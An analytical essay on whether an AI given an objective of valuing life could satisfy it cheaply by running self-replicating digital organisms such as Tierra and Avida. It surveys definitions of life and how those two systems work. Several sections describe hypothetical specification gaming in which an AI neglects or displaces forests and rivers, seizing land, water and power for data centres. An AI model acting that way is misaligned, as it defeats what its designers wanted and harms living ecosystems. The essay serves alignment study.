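# Artificial-life simulations as a cheap way to satisfy an AI objective of valuing life

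## What would it mean to give an AI the goal of promoting life?

A life-valuing objective is a goal that credits an artificial agent for the existence, amount or variety of life. Philosophers, a chemist interested in space settlement and, more recently, a handful of AI researchers have argued that powerful agents should protect or promote life or nature as a whole, and not only human wishes. But biologists and philosophers have never agreed on a definition of life. Some common definitions are based on self-replication with variation, in which a thing makes copies of itself, the copies sometimes differ, and later copies can inherit the differences. Certain computer programs also do this, so an AI whose goal used such a definition might get credit for running them without helping forests, animals or people.

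An AI agent's objective is a rule that scores each way the world might turn out. The agent predicts what each available action would lead to and takes the action with the highest expected score. If the rule's designer leaves out something they care about, the agent has no reason to protect it unless doing so raises the score.

A life-valuing objective has two parts, and it helps to keep them apart. The membership test decides whether a thing counts as life at all. The measure says how much credit the things that count earn. With T for the test and M for the measure, the score of a world w is

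score(w) = M( all things x in w for which T(x) = yes )

How much life a place contains depends on both the measure and the test for what counts as alive. The plants in a hectare of old meadow and a hectare of fertilised maize are alive by any sensible test. By late summer the maize probably has more mass, but the meadow has far more plant species. If the measure is the number of individual organisms, the plants hardly matter, because the bacteria in the soil vastly outnumber them. Changing the test for what counts as alive can affect the result just as much. Viruses copy themselves only inside the cells of other organisms, and a count that includes them is very different from one that doesn't.

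AI researchers use the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective in a way its author did not want. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every piece of litter it drops into its bin. A robot that tips the bin out and collects the same litter again will outscore one that cleans the floor and stops. The robot is working as designed, but its owner wanted a clean floor and rewarded it for collecting litter instead.

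A digital organism is a program, or a pattern in a simulated world, that copies itself or whose makers claim that it does. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, and in Avida, a later, similar system, short programs compete for computing resources. Copying errors produce variants, and those that copy themselves best take over. An AI could use such programs to game its objective only if they pass the objective's membership test and its measure gives them enough credit that running them scores higher than looking after a wetland.

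### Who has proposed life as a goal

The oldest source of the idea is biocentric ethics, the view that living things matter morally in themselves, not just for their use to people. The physician and theologian Albert Schweitzer wrote that being good means "to preserve life, to promote life" and to bring life capable of development to its highest value. The philosopher Paul Taylor held in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that each organism has a good of its own.

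*Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space*, a 2009 article in *Bioethics* by Michael Mautner, turned this attitude into something close to an objective. Mautner, a chemist who has studied how microorganisms and plants grow on meteorite material, distinguishes three positions. Biocentric ethics, as he describes it, favours conserving existing species. Biotic ethics values the cycle in which genes code for proteins that help copy the genes, and it welcomes new forms of life that continue the cycle. Panbiotic ethics seeks to maximise life in every habitat that life can reach.

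Mautner defines life narrowly, as a process whose outcome is the self-reproduction of complex molecular patterns, though he grants that what counts as life is more a matter of judgement than of science. Without the word "molecular", a self-copying program would arguably qualify. He also argues that survival and propagation are the effective purpose of organisms, because organisms behave as if they pursued them. Digital organisms behave that way too, but his definition excludes them because they are not molecular.

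His measure is biomass added up over time, which he calls BIOTA and writes as

BIOTA = ∫ B(t) dt

where B(t) is the total biomass at time t, the unit is the kilogram-year, and the integral runs over the habitable lifetime of the universe. He estimates that the carbon-rich asteroids could supply 6 × 10²⁰ kg of biomass. Kept alive for the five billion years that the Sun has left, that makes 3 × 10³⁰ kilogram-years.

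The formula leaves out much that Mautner cares about. A kilogram of bacteria counts the same as a kilogram of elephant. Half the biomass for twice as long gives the same total, though he thinks it preferable that life should last as long as possible. He also says that the quality of life matters and that people may wish to maximise conscious life, but the integral includes neither. According to a footnote, the integral reaches its maximum when all matter has been converted to biomass and made to last. These omissions do little harm when the formula guides human deliberation, because readers will supply the missing considerations, but an optimiser would not. Mautner would in any case refuse to hand the goal to a machine. He writes that replacing humans with robots would eliminate biological life, and that control should stay with biological brains, which have a stake in continuing it.

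Writers on AI have mostly proposed less than a goal of promoting life. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) observed that an approach based on interests or needs may overlook the intrinsic value of the environment. Hou and Green's *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) proposed five values for AI systems, including human survival and sustainable existence across generations. Thexm second of these covers other species as part of the environment that future people will need. In *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, Gaffney, Carrero-Martinez and colleagues want planetary stability to guide how people develop and deploy AI, rather than to be an AI agent's own goal. *Greening the Universe* has the broadest aim of these works. In it, an environmental philosopher hopes for a long-term future in space shaped by a rich and changing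 ecosphere, and rejects maximising intelligence and pleasure alone.

Korecki (2024), in *Biospheric AI*, comes closer to an AI that values life. He argues that an ethics centred on humans, or on sentient beings, cannot ensure that AI won't damage the biosphere. *AI Needs Biospheric Ethics*, an anonymous 2025 conference submission with nearly the same abstract, sets out the argument in steps. Humans depend on the biosphere as organs depend on a body, so harming the biosphere harms humans; AI should not harm humans; therefore AI should not harm the biosphere. This argument only prohibits harm, but the paper treats the long-term flourishing of the biosphere as a possible fuller goal. Its answer to the worry that an AI might kill humans because they destroy the biosphere is that humans are part of what the rule protects.

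A prohibition is harder to game than a goal of maximising a quantity, but this prohibition still depends on a quantity. Its simpler wording defines harm to the biosphere as an overall reduction in the number of living beings that the biosphere's systems can support. Read literally, this means a lake full of algae could make up for a felled forest. Digital organisms could too, if a data centre counted as part of those systems. The paper defines the biosphere as all life on Earth, co-dependent and co-evolving, which suggests that digital organisms are excluded but doesn't quite settle the question.

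Trent Northen and Mingxun Wang, of Bioaligned Labs, have tried to train language models to have a regard for living systems, rather than giving them a written objective. In *Bioalignment* (2026), they gave ten models fifty engineering problems and asked how likely various sources of ideas were to yield an advance. For a lightweight material, the sources included the club of the mantis shrimp and computer screening of simulated atoms. The average gap between the biological and synthetic estimates ranged from −0.14 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to +0.22 for Claude Opus 4.5. This gap measures a preference for borrowing ideas from biology, which is weak evidence of whether a model would spare a forest.

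The later experiments are more relevant. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Teach reality, not ethics*, trained five open models on documented cases of how people, ecosystems and AI depend on one another, then had them allocate resources under rising pressure. Llama-3.3-70B made harmful choices in 70 of 300 decisions before the training and in none afterwards. On a second test with fixed options, the trained model still chose harm in about 64% of the irreversible cases at the two highest levels of pressure. At one of the lower levels, the model was told to treat a single metric as its sole objective, which resembles a badly written goal, but even the untrained Llama made no harmful choices there on the allocation test. All 70 came at the top two levels, and at the lower of those two it was told to ignore side effects. A model that follows such an instruction is not gaming a specification, so these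 results bear only loosely on the problem of a life-valuing AI.

More important here, the training presents living systems partly as a source of solutions that an AI could use, in materials or algorithms for example. That reason for keeping a forest lasts only until a simulation can supply the same solutions, and Northen and Wang themselves warned in *Bioalignment* about models that "treat biological systems as fully simulable". They also do not want models to get credit simply for favoring life. *Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) included scenarios about crop pests and pathogens in which going ahead is the correct answer, to catch models that had become too protective.

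### An early objection

The central difficulty had already come up on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, in a thread called *Maximizing life universally*. The thread dates from 2012 or later, since one reply points to a course on Coursera, which opened that year. The original poster disliked pain and pleasure as moral standards, partly because drugs can manipulate them, and proposed valuing life instead, defined using ideas from physics and information theory. The poster suggested maximising either "the amount of computation energy causes before dissolving into high entropy" or the number of orderly events, but added that this was "probably severely wrong".

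A list of actions that might serve the goal followed, including minimising killing, having many children, sustainable agriculture, building computers, colonising space and, finally, creating superintelligence, even if that ended humanity. Farms and computers count towards the same total. The proposal began as a definition of life but turned into a measure of computation, so it no longer distinguishes living things from a processor doing pointless arithmetic. An AI that filled the planet with data centres would be doing roughly what this objective specifies, rather than gaming it.

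Several replies compared the poster's values to those of a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that turns everything into paperclips because it values nothing else. In one of them, the commenter said a life-maximiser would probably "fill the universe with some simple thing that qualifies as life", and guessed that this would be bacteria, perhaps fractal-shaped or of many different kinds, depending on how exactly someone specified the goal.

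The remark is only a few sentences long and comes without an argument, but the reasoning is easy to supply. If an AI gets equal credit for everything that passes the test for life, its best plan is to find whatever passes using the fewest resources and make as much of it as possible. If variety is also rewarded, the best plan is to make many different kinds of things that each take few resources. The remark assumes that the AI is a maximiser powerful enough to carry out the plan, and that the measure gives no extra credit for complexity or minds.

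Another commenter saw in the proposal the Repugnant Conclusion, the result in population ethics that a vast population of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that flourishes. The commenter asked what would happen if the number of lives rose only as their quality fell. The original poster replied, qualifying the answer with "I think", that the aim was to use free energy, not to multiply lives.

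Not everyone would see a universe of bacteria as a refutation. Mautner recommends sending capsules of microorganisms to young solar systems, hoping that some of the new life will evolve into civilisations. The objection applies to people who wanted forests and whales but wrote a rule that bacteria satisfy. They may not have wanted a maximum at all. *Why maximize human life*, another forum post, makes the same point about humans, arguing that wanting humanity not to die out calls for enough humans and "in no way necessitates maximization".

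### From bacteria to programs

In a version of this example with digital organisms instead of the bacterium, an AI with real influence over land, energy and money has an objective of valuing life. The objective counts anything that self-replicates with variation as life, and the AI gets credit for the number or variety of such things. It finds that a data centre produces more of them, at lower cost, than a restored river does. Two kinds of harm could follow. In neglect, the AI fails to give living things the protection or help that the objective's author expected. The river dries up, for example, because the AI spent the budget on processors. In displacement, the AI takes land, water or power that living things need and uses it for host systems, the hardware and software that run digital organisms. Neglect requires only that the AI gets more credit from simulations for the same effort. Displacement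 also requires that the AI can seize what it needs, and that it loses less credit with each habitat it destroys than it gains.

Very little published work addresses this exact scenario. The forum reply has the right structure but is about bacteria. The physicist Adrian Kent has warned about a related problem, lives that are easy to emulate. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* makes the general point that even a well-designed artificial general intelligence (an AI with broad abilities at or above human level) could be catastrophic for some nonhumans if its designers built it to serve humans or other nonhumans. Digital organisms could be those other nonhumans, though this is an inference. The remaining material is scattered across artificial-life research, the philosophy of biology, ethics and alignment theory, and connecting it takes further inference. No published experiment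 appears to have given an agent a life-valuing objective and let it choose between a simulation and a living ecosystem.

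## What do definitions based on self-replication with variation require?

In 2011, the biologist Edward Trifonov derived the shortest definition of this kind from 123 existing definitions of life. He counted their words, sorted the defining terms into nine groups of similar meaning, and looked for the smallest set of groups that would still make an inclusive definition. He thought two groups, reproduction and evolution, were enough, and combined them into "Life is self-reproduction with variations."

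*Temporal Retention of Information as a Biosignature* (2026) still cites the formula as a precedent for a broader idea of life, because the formula covers far more than biological life. That breadth is useful when looking for unfamiliar organisms on other planets, but it is a risk in an AI's test for what counts as life.

Critics have attacked both the method and the result. Zhuravlev (2012), in *Definition by Means of Indefiniteness*, objected that statistics cannot find a characteristic that is absent from the sample, so counting the words people have written about life would not reveal any feature of life that those writers all missed. The definitions in the literature also vary widely in kind. Koh and Ling (2023), in *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life*, compiled a table of 135 definitions, mostly from two earlier collections. It includes the physiologist Claude Bernard's "Life is creation"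 and a 1934 dictionary entry that covers the life of a company.

Zhuravlev also doubted that the counting contributed much to the definition. In his reading, Trifonov chose the final terms by judging how inclusive they were, without measuring it. The definition also doesn't specify what reproduces, so a soap bubble that splits into two smaller bubbles would satisfy it. Requiring the variations to be heritable would exclude most such cases, since a lopsided bubble doesn't pass on its shape to the bubbles it splits into.

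The physicist Sean Carroll raised a different objection in a blog post called *Do I Not Live?*. He has no children, and joked that he would fail the definition. He thought it would be silly to deny that an organism as complex as any on Earth was alive just because it could not reproduce. In a city where taxis are yellow and all other cars are blue, "yellow car" identifies the taxis but doesn't explain what a taxi is. The comparison fits the AI problem well, because an agent that gets credit for taxis and recognises them by colour can paint more cars yellow.

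### NASA's definition, word by word

In 1994 a NASA panel proposed that life is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Writers usually cite the biochemist Gerald Joyce, who published the wording that year. This definition is stricter than Trifonov's formula, but how much stricter depends on how one reads each term.

According to Benner (2010), in *Q&A: Life, synthetic biology and risk*, the panelists used "self-sustaining" to mean that no intelligent being, such as a gardener or keeper, has to provide the sustenance. A self-sustaining system can still need things from outside, as animals need food. Joyce (2012), in *Bit by Bit*, instead took the term to mean that everything the system needs in order to evolve must be part of the system that is evolving. His laboratory had made pairs of RNA enzymes that build each other by joining two smaller pieces of RNA. The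 pieces come in thousands of versions, which allows millions of combinations, and the combinations that copy themselves most efficiently come to dominate. Joyce described this as self-sustained evolution. But the chemists supply the pieces, so the enzymes don't seem to be self-sustaining on Benner's account.

The keeper reading is awkward for an AI that is supposed to look after life, because the AI's care could stop organisms from counting as life. Digital organisms in a data centre would fail this reading as long as the AI kept the power on. So would the animals in a zoo, and perhaps the fish in a river that the AI had to top up every dry summer.

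"Chemical" excludes programs on any ordinary reading, as "molecular" does in Mautner's definition. Benner defended the word as a statement of what scientists believe is possible, and wrote that people would revise the definition at once if they met a talking being of pure energy. So the word reflects a belief about what exists, and gives no reason why only chemistry should matter. Hintze (2026) leaves it out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* because he regards it as a constraint carried over from life on Earth. The word also leaves a loophole, because a processor consists of silicon and metals, and a literal-minded agent might count a program running on it as a process in a chemical system. To close it, the definition would have to require that the things that copy themselves and vary are molecules or are made of them.

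A definition that says "capable of" evolution requires only the potential to evolve. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (2020) takes this wording to mean that the capacity to evolve in future is the critical feature. The wording doesn't specify the conditions under which the system must have that capacity. Frozen bacteria, for example, can evolve once someone thaws them. If the definition drops "chemical", a program saved on a disk could also qualify, because it can evolve once someone runs it. An AI that got credit for stored copies wouldn't need to pay for the electricity to run them.

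The definition is also unclear about what the "system" is. An individual can sustain itself, but evolution takes generations, so only a lineage can evolve. *The essence of life* (2016) calls the definition "essentially defective" for mixing the two and proposes splitting it. An AI that counts living systems would need to know whether a herd of 200 deer is one system or 200.

Hintze points out that no known organism copies itself entirely unaided. Humans, for example, need a mate, and amino acids that their bodies can't make. But the "self" in "self-replication" still excludes some things, and his example is a bus schedule. Planners improve schedules with genetic algorithms, which are programs that copy candidate solutions, alter the copies and keep the best. The schedules vary and undergo selection, but they don't self-replicate, because the algorithm does the copying.

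### A checklist

Darwinian evolution needs reproduction, heritable variation and differences in reproductive success. Suppose one variant leaves 5% more offspring per generation than another. If its descendants inherit the advantage and the two start out equally common, it will outnumber the other by about 130 to 1 after a hundred generations, since 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131. If they don't inherit it, the advantage disappears after one generation.

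These conditions, with the two that NASA's wording adds, make a checklist for any candidate:

1. Copying: does the thing make copies of itself that can make further copies?
2. Heritable variation: do the copies sometimes differ, and do later copies inherit the differences?
3. Selection: do some of the inherited differences lead to more offspring than others?
4. Dependence on a host: how much of the copying and upkeep does something else do?
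5. Chemical substrate: are the things that copy themselves and vary molecules, or do they consist of molecules?

Trifonov's formula requires the first item and, read literally, only half of the second. A minimal Darwinian definition requires the first three. NASA's definition adds the fifth and some version of the fourth. The fourth is a matter of degree because every living thing depends on something.

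A thing can meet the replication requirement but fail the variation requirement if it copies itself exactly. Hintze gives the example of a language model that copies the file holding its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The copies are identical, so selection has no differences to act on. He adds that selection usually lowers mutation rates, since most mutations that have any effect are harmful. A replicator that could copy itself perfectly would therefore end up doing so, and would stop evolving. An AI that wanted to keep getting credit under a Darwinian definition might have to keep introducing copying errors.

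### Five awkward cases

The table applies the checklist to five cases. Most of the entries, including those for crystals and computer viruses, are inferences from the wording of the definitions.

| Case | Copying | Heritable variation | Selection | Host | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mule | No, though its cells divide | No | No | None, beyond food and habitat | Yes |
| Virus | Yes, inside a cell | Yes | Yes | The cell supplies the copying machinery | Yes |
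| Salt crystal | In a weak sense | Hardly any | No | A salt solution | Yes |
| Computer virus | Yes | Usually none | Not without variation | A computer and its software | No |
| Car | Only through factories | In designs, not in single cars | Among designs | Factories, mines and workers | No |

Mules are alive and almost always sterile. Chodasewicz (2013), in *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life*, calls this one of the major arguments against the NASA definition but maintains that the argument fails. He treats life as a collective phenomenon, which suggests the reply that populations evolve and a mule is alive because evolving populations produced it. A reader of Carroll's post similarly asked whether a thing belongs to a kind that can reproduce. Either reply works if the aim is to describe nature. But an objective that applied the test to one animal at a time would still give no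 credit for mules, most worker bees or elephants too old to breed.

Viruses easily pass the first three items, but they depend on a host. *Viruses in astrobiology* (2022) reports that some scientists exclude them because they can't use outside matter and energy to build internal order, as cells do. Others think it is enough that viruses reproduce, evolve and carry genes that follow the same rules as those of cells. Joyce's reading also seems to exclude viruses, because the machinery that copies them belongs to the cell. A definition that includes viruses has to allow heavy dependence on a host, which makes it harder to exclude programs for that dependence.

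A salt crystal in a saturated solution grows by repeating its pattern, and if it breaks, the fragments seed new crystals with the same pattern. The new crystals differ in size and shape, so they arguably satisfy Trifonov's formula. They fail the Darwinian test because a crystal's chips and defects mostly don't reappear in the crystals it seeds.

A computer virus copies itself far more reliably than a crystal does, but the copies are normally identical. Some viruses change their own code, typically by encrypting it differently each time so that scanners won't recognise it. These changes seldom accumulate into improvements over generations, and the improved versions usually come from programmers. Digital organisms in evolving systems differ from ordinary computer viruses mainly on the second and third items.

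Schmidhuber (2006), in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, argued that cars are alive by most definitions that artificial-life researchers offer, because they multiply and evolve. Cars need mines, factories and workers to multiply, but an animal's DNA isn't enough to produce another animal either, since that also takes a womb, bacteria and much else. He compared the DNA to a car builder's manual in the glove compartment.

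Individual cars lack heritable variation because they have no offspring that inherit from them. The factory doesn't work from the manual in a particular car, so a misprint in that manual won't turn up in next year's model. This is a better reason to exclude cars than the fact that people read the manual while a cell reads its own DNA. A virus doesn't read its own genes either, so that test would exclude viruses too. Car designs are harder to exclude, since engineers copy them with changes and buyers decide which ones last. Whether cars qualify therefore depends on whether the definition is applied to individual cars or to designs, and an AI with a loosely worded objective could choose whichever unit scored better.

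### Other kinds of definition

Hintze distinguishes five families of definitions. Thermodynamic definitions describe life as something that keeps itself in order by consuming free energy from its surroundings, an idea he traces to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. The chemoton, a model by the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti, requires a metabolism, a membrane and an information template that work together. Autopoietic definitions, from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, describe life as a network that produces its own components and boundary. For the fourth family, Darwinian definitions, Hintze uses NASA's wording. Holistic definitions treat life as a cluster of properties or a matter of degree.

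Trifonov's formula belongs to the Darwinian family, although it mentions neither inheritance nor selection. NASA's definition does too, but its term "self-sustaining" also draws partly on the earlier three families. The choice of family changes which mistakes an AI could exploit. A crude thermodynamic test might count a candle flame as alive, because the flame consumes free energy and holds its shape. The chemoton test excludes viruses and most programs. The holistic family, as Hintze notes, gives no sharp test.

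Darwinian definitions appeal to people partly because tests that look only at individuals can count flames as alive. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (2025) cites the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who point out that many clearly non-living systems share visible properties with living ones. Requiring evolution makes it harder for a flame to qualify as alive, but not necessarily for a computer simulation.

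Researchers today favour Darwinian definitions of life less strongly than their fame might suggest. For *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) emailed researchers whose papers bore on the question, asking for definitions of no more than about three sentences, and collected 68. They sorted these by hand into overlapping categories, with 18 under thermodynamics and energy and 14 under replication, reproduction, evolution or heredity. Seven people argued against a strong definition. The replication group included Chris Adami, a co-creator of Avida, who wrote that life is "information that can replicate itself". That definition doesn't mention chemistry, so a program could meet it.

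They then had three language models rate how closely each pair of definitions agreed, from −1 to 1, and sorted the definitions into eight clusters by the average ratings. Two clusters centre on self-replication and hold 11 definitions in total. The two largest clusters hold 45 in total and are more about goal-directed self-maintenance and the use of energy. The clusters are not very robust, since the three models grouped or separated only 54% of the pairs the same way.

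*Biological Theory* published *What Lives?* (2026) the following year. The respondents were hand-picked, and two of the paper's authors contributed definitions. The preprint disclaims statistical representativeness. Even so, the contrast with Trifonov supports Zhuravlev's worry about samples, because reproduction no longer looks like the obvious core in a different set of definitions. And 54% of the definitions treat life as continuous, which fits badly with a yes-or-no membership test.

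### Writing a definition when none is agreed

The philosopher Carol Cleland and the astrobiologist Christopher Chyba argue that no survey or clever wording can define life until there is a theory of it. They compare life to water, which people could describe as clear, wet and good for thirst, but couldn't identify as a substance until they had a theory of molecules. Life is harder to define because everything alive on Earth shares an ancestor, so a feature that all known organisms have may be essential to life or may only be inherited.

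The philosopher Edouard Machery argued in 2012 that defining life is either impossible or pointless. If "life" means the everyday concept, he thought, psychological evidence suggests that such concepts don't have definitions. If it means a scientific concept, different sciences can each define it for their own purposes, and no single definition is the right one. *Life's mechanism* (2020) responds to his related point that even "dog" has exceptions by arguing that a long-winded definition can still be used to distinguish dogs from wolves with high confidence.

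That is a fair answer for a zoologist, who has to sort animals that already exist and that nobody bred to exploit a definition. It is much less reassuring for an AI objective, because an agent with a laboratory or a data centre can make things that nobody had in mind when writing the definition, and it has a reason to make whichever ones meet the definition with the fewest resources.

Scientists are still discussing how to define life. *Defining Life* (Kofman, Adami and colleagues, 2026) is a conversation among 33 authors, many of whom had answered the earlier survey. Biologists can work without an agreed definition. They can study viruses without deciding whether viruses are alive, and NASA can revise its working definition if a probe finds something unexpected.

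Designers who give an AI the objective of valuing life can't leave the question open in the same way, because the test for what counts as alive has to return some answer for everything the AI might make. This is true even if they train the AI on examples of living and non-living things instead of writing an explicit definition. The AI will still treat a new case one way or the other, and the designers may not know which until it acts.

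If the sceptics are right, the designers also can't defend their test by saying that it captures what life really is. They would have to decide what they want the AI to protect and write the test accordingly. Designers who care about forests and whales have a reason to require cells, whether or not all life in the universe needs them. They would have a reason to leave the requirement out if they cared about evolution wherever it occurs, but should then expect some programs to pass the test.

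## Do the programs in Tierra and Avida meet the definition?

The programs in both systems largely meet the definition. They satisfy the first three items on the checklist, which are copying, heritable variation and selection. People who deny that the programs are alive usually point to the last two, dependence on a host and the lack of chemistry. There is also some doubt whether Tierra's programs satisfy the definition of life that their creator proposed.

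### How Tierra works

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) set out to create life in a computer, not to model it. His programs run on a virtual computer, which is software that imitates a machine he designed. He chose this partly for safety, because programs that mutated in the machine code of a real computer might spread like viruses, and their changing code would make them hard to eradicate. Ordinary machine code is also so brittle that almost any random change breaks a working program, which leaves evolution with hardly anything to select.

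Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, and programs find places in the code by pattern instead of by numerical address. Each jump instruction is followed by a short string of 0s and 1s. The system searches outward through memory for the nearest complementary string, which has the 0s and 1s swapped, and the program continues running from there. Ray borrowed the idea from proteins, which bind to each other when their surfaces fit.

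The programs occupy a block of memory, which Ray called the soup, with room for 60,000 instructions. Each program can write only to its own stretch of memory and to another it has reserved for its offspring. But it can read and execute any nearby code, including other programs' code.

In Tierra, memory represents space and processor time represents energy. A routine called the slicer runs a few instructions from each program in turn. Ray could make the number of instructions depend on a program's length, and this setting determines whether selection favours short programs, long ones or neither.

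He wrote the first program by hand. This ancestor is 80 instructions long, and 48 of those do nothing except form the patterns that jumps and searches look for. It reproduces in four steps:

1. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and its end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It reserves a block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
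4. It executes a "divide" instruction. The system gives the copy a virtual processor of its own, and the parent returns to step 2.

The program executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 to make each later one. After about 400,000 instructions, the soup holds about 375 programs and is 80% full. That would have taken about two minutes on the laptop Ray used for most of the development work.

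At that point another routine, the reaper, starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, so the risk of removal generally rises with age, but programs whose instructions produce errors move up the queue and tend to be removed sooner. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that without a reaper "the creatures would live forever" and there would be no room for new ones.

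Mutations enter in three ways. The system flips random bits anywhere in the soup, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed. It also flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between one in 12 and one in 31 copies of the ancestor contains an error. Finally, instructions occasionally produce the wrong result. For example, the one that adds one to a number sometimes adds two or nothing.

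### Parasites and their successors

These mutations can't directly change a program's length, but they can make the program miscalculate it. The pattern 1100 marks the start of the ancestor's copying routine, and 1110 marks the end of the whole program. If a mutation turns the 1100 into 1110, the program treats that point as its end and calculates its length as 45. It then copies only its first 45 instructions, so the offspring has no copying routine.

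This offspring can't reproduce when it is alone in the soup. But its search for a copying routine may reach the code of a neighbour a few hundred instructions away. The offspring then copies itself by executing the neighbour's routine. Ray called such programs parasites, and they typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. Other forms followed, each exploiting or resisting the ones already there.

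| Form | Length (instructions) | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | With its own code |
| Parasite | 45 | With the copying routine of a nearby program |
| Resistant host | 79 | With its own code, which the 45-instruction parasite can't exploit for long |
| Later parasite | 51 | With the copying routine of the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | With its own code, plus the processors of parasites that run it |
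| Social form | 61 | Only beside a similar program |
| Cheater | 27 | By capturing execution as it passes between social programs |

The hyper-parasite differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine loads the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor instead of returning control to the parasite's code. From then on, that processor copies the hyper-parasite. This drives the parasites to extinction and leaves a population of close relatives. Among these relatives, social forms evolved that catch each other's jumps, which lets them use shorter patterns and programs.

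With mutation switched off, hosts and parasites rose and fell in cycles, as predators and prey do in nature. Standish explains in *Tierra's missing neutrality* that parasites copy themselves faster because they are shorter. They displace the hosts until many parasites have no host within reach, and then parasite numbers drop. Parasites can also help keep a community diverse. Ray started a soup with 20 sizes of host, and only eight were left at the end of the run. When he repeated the experiment with a parasite added, 16 size classes survived, including the parasite.

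Ray designed only the ancestor, which he wrote to debug the simulator. He contrasted Tierra with simulations that work like Hintze's bus schedules, where the software does the copying and picks the best by a formula the programmer wrote. Tierra has no such formula, and a program is fit if it leaves more copies than its neighbours. Ray's choice of slice size could still favour short programs, but he didn't specify parasitism or any defence against it.

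### How Avida works

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown built Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Each program has its own memory and virtual processor and occupies one cell of a grid whose edges wrap around. In the usual set-up, programs don't execute each other's code, so parasites like Tierra's can't arise. This makes Avida less lively than Tierra but much easier to use for controlled experiments.

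An Avida program first executes an instruction that reserves memory for its offspring. It then runs a loop in which a copy instruction copies one instruction per pass, until the program has copied itself. Finally, a divide instruction splits off the offspring, which goes into the parent's cell or one of the eight around it. The offspring replaces any program already in that cell, so every birth on a full grid causes a death and Avida needs no reaper.

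A program's merit determines its share of processor time. The environment supplies 32-bit binary numbers, and programs can raise their merit by performing logic operations on them. The standard environment rewards nine such tasks. The easiest double a program's merit. One of these is NOT, which turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. The hardest task, EQU, multiplies merit by 32. The rewards multiply together, so a program that performs all nine tasks gets 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times the processor time of an equally long program that performs none.

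In *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, Adami compares processor time to the carbon source that bacteria feed on in a dish, and the code for the logic tasks to genes for metabolism. The comparison is loose, since extra processor time only makes Avida's programs run faster, and they don't use it to build or repair anything.

### The evolution of a complex function

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to study the evolution of EQU, an operation that compares two numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, nand, and a program must use it at least five times to perform EQU. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions and couldn't copy itself.

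The experiment began with 50 populations, each made up of 3,600 identical programs that could copy themselves but perform no logic tasks. These ancestors had 50 instructions, 35 of which were filler. Each copy contained 0.225 mutations on average, and each run lasted for nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's copying speed. Programs that could perform the logic task EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations.

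In one of the 23, the researchers followed the winning lineage mutation by mutation. EQU first appeared at the 111th step, counting only generations in which the offspring differed from its parent. The program had 60 instructions by then, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed the function. Only one mutation separated this program from its parent, which couldn't perform EQU. The mutation just before that had knocked out a simpler task and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed this harmful mutation in the program that performed EQU, it lost the function.

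They also varied the rewards. When they left one or two of the simpler tasks unrewarded, EQU evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34%), compared with 46% when they rewarded every task. The difference could be due to chance. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though these populations produced more distinct programs on average.

The result is strong evidence of heritable variation and selection. Programs inherited the code for simple tasks, later mutations reused parts of it, and the lineage kept the changes that brought rewards. A random search would have had almost no chance of assembling 35 instructions that work together all at once. But the outcome also depended heavily on the table of rewards, which people wrote. Microbiologists likewise choose the sugar in a dish of bacteria, and the bacteria still copy themselves and evolve, as the programs do.

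### Replicators that nobody wrote

An AI's definition of life could exclude the ancestors in Tierra and in most Avida experiments by requiring that life arise without a designer, because people wrote those programs. This requirement would not exclude all digital organisms, though, because some random programs can copy themselves.

LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, generated a billion random Avida programs at each of three lengths and found 6 self-replicators at length 8, 58 at length 15 and 106 at length 30. They counted a program as a self-replicator only if its offspring could also reproduce. After a thousand generations of evolution, all but about 3% of these lineages had more than doubled their fitness. The exceptions show that a program can copy itself and still be a poor starting point for evolution. People don't seem to be especially good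 at designing starting points. All 58 length-15 replicators evolved at least one logic task in at least one of ten runs, and the standard hand-written ancestor did so in only one of its ten.

C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, tested every possible program of length 8, about 209 billion. Of these, 914 could copy themselves, or about one in 230 million, while no program of length 7 could. In each of 200 runs, the researchers then put ten copies of each of the 914 into a single population and let them compete. Three of the programs won 131 of the runs.

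An AI could therefore get undesigned replicators by generating random programs and keeping the few that copy themselves. These would be undesigned only in a limited sense, because people gave Avida's language single instructions for reserving memory, copying and dividing so that programs could reproduce. All 914 replicators contain all three. LaBar and his co-authors point out that the frequency of replicators depends on the instruction set. Replicators would presumably be much rarer in a language without such instructions.

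### Applying the checklist

*Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* states that Avida meets the requirements for copying, heritable variation and selection. Tierra also meets all three. Both systems therefore meet Trifonov's formula and the minimal Darwinian definition. They also seem to meet an older definition from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who proposed in 1975 to regard as alive any population whose members show multiplication, heredity and variation (quoted in Rennard, 2004, *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*).

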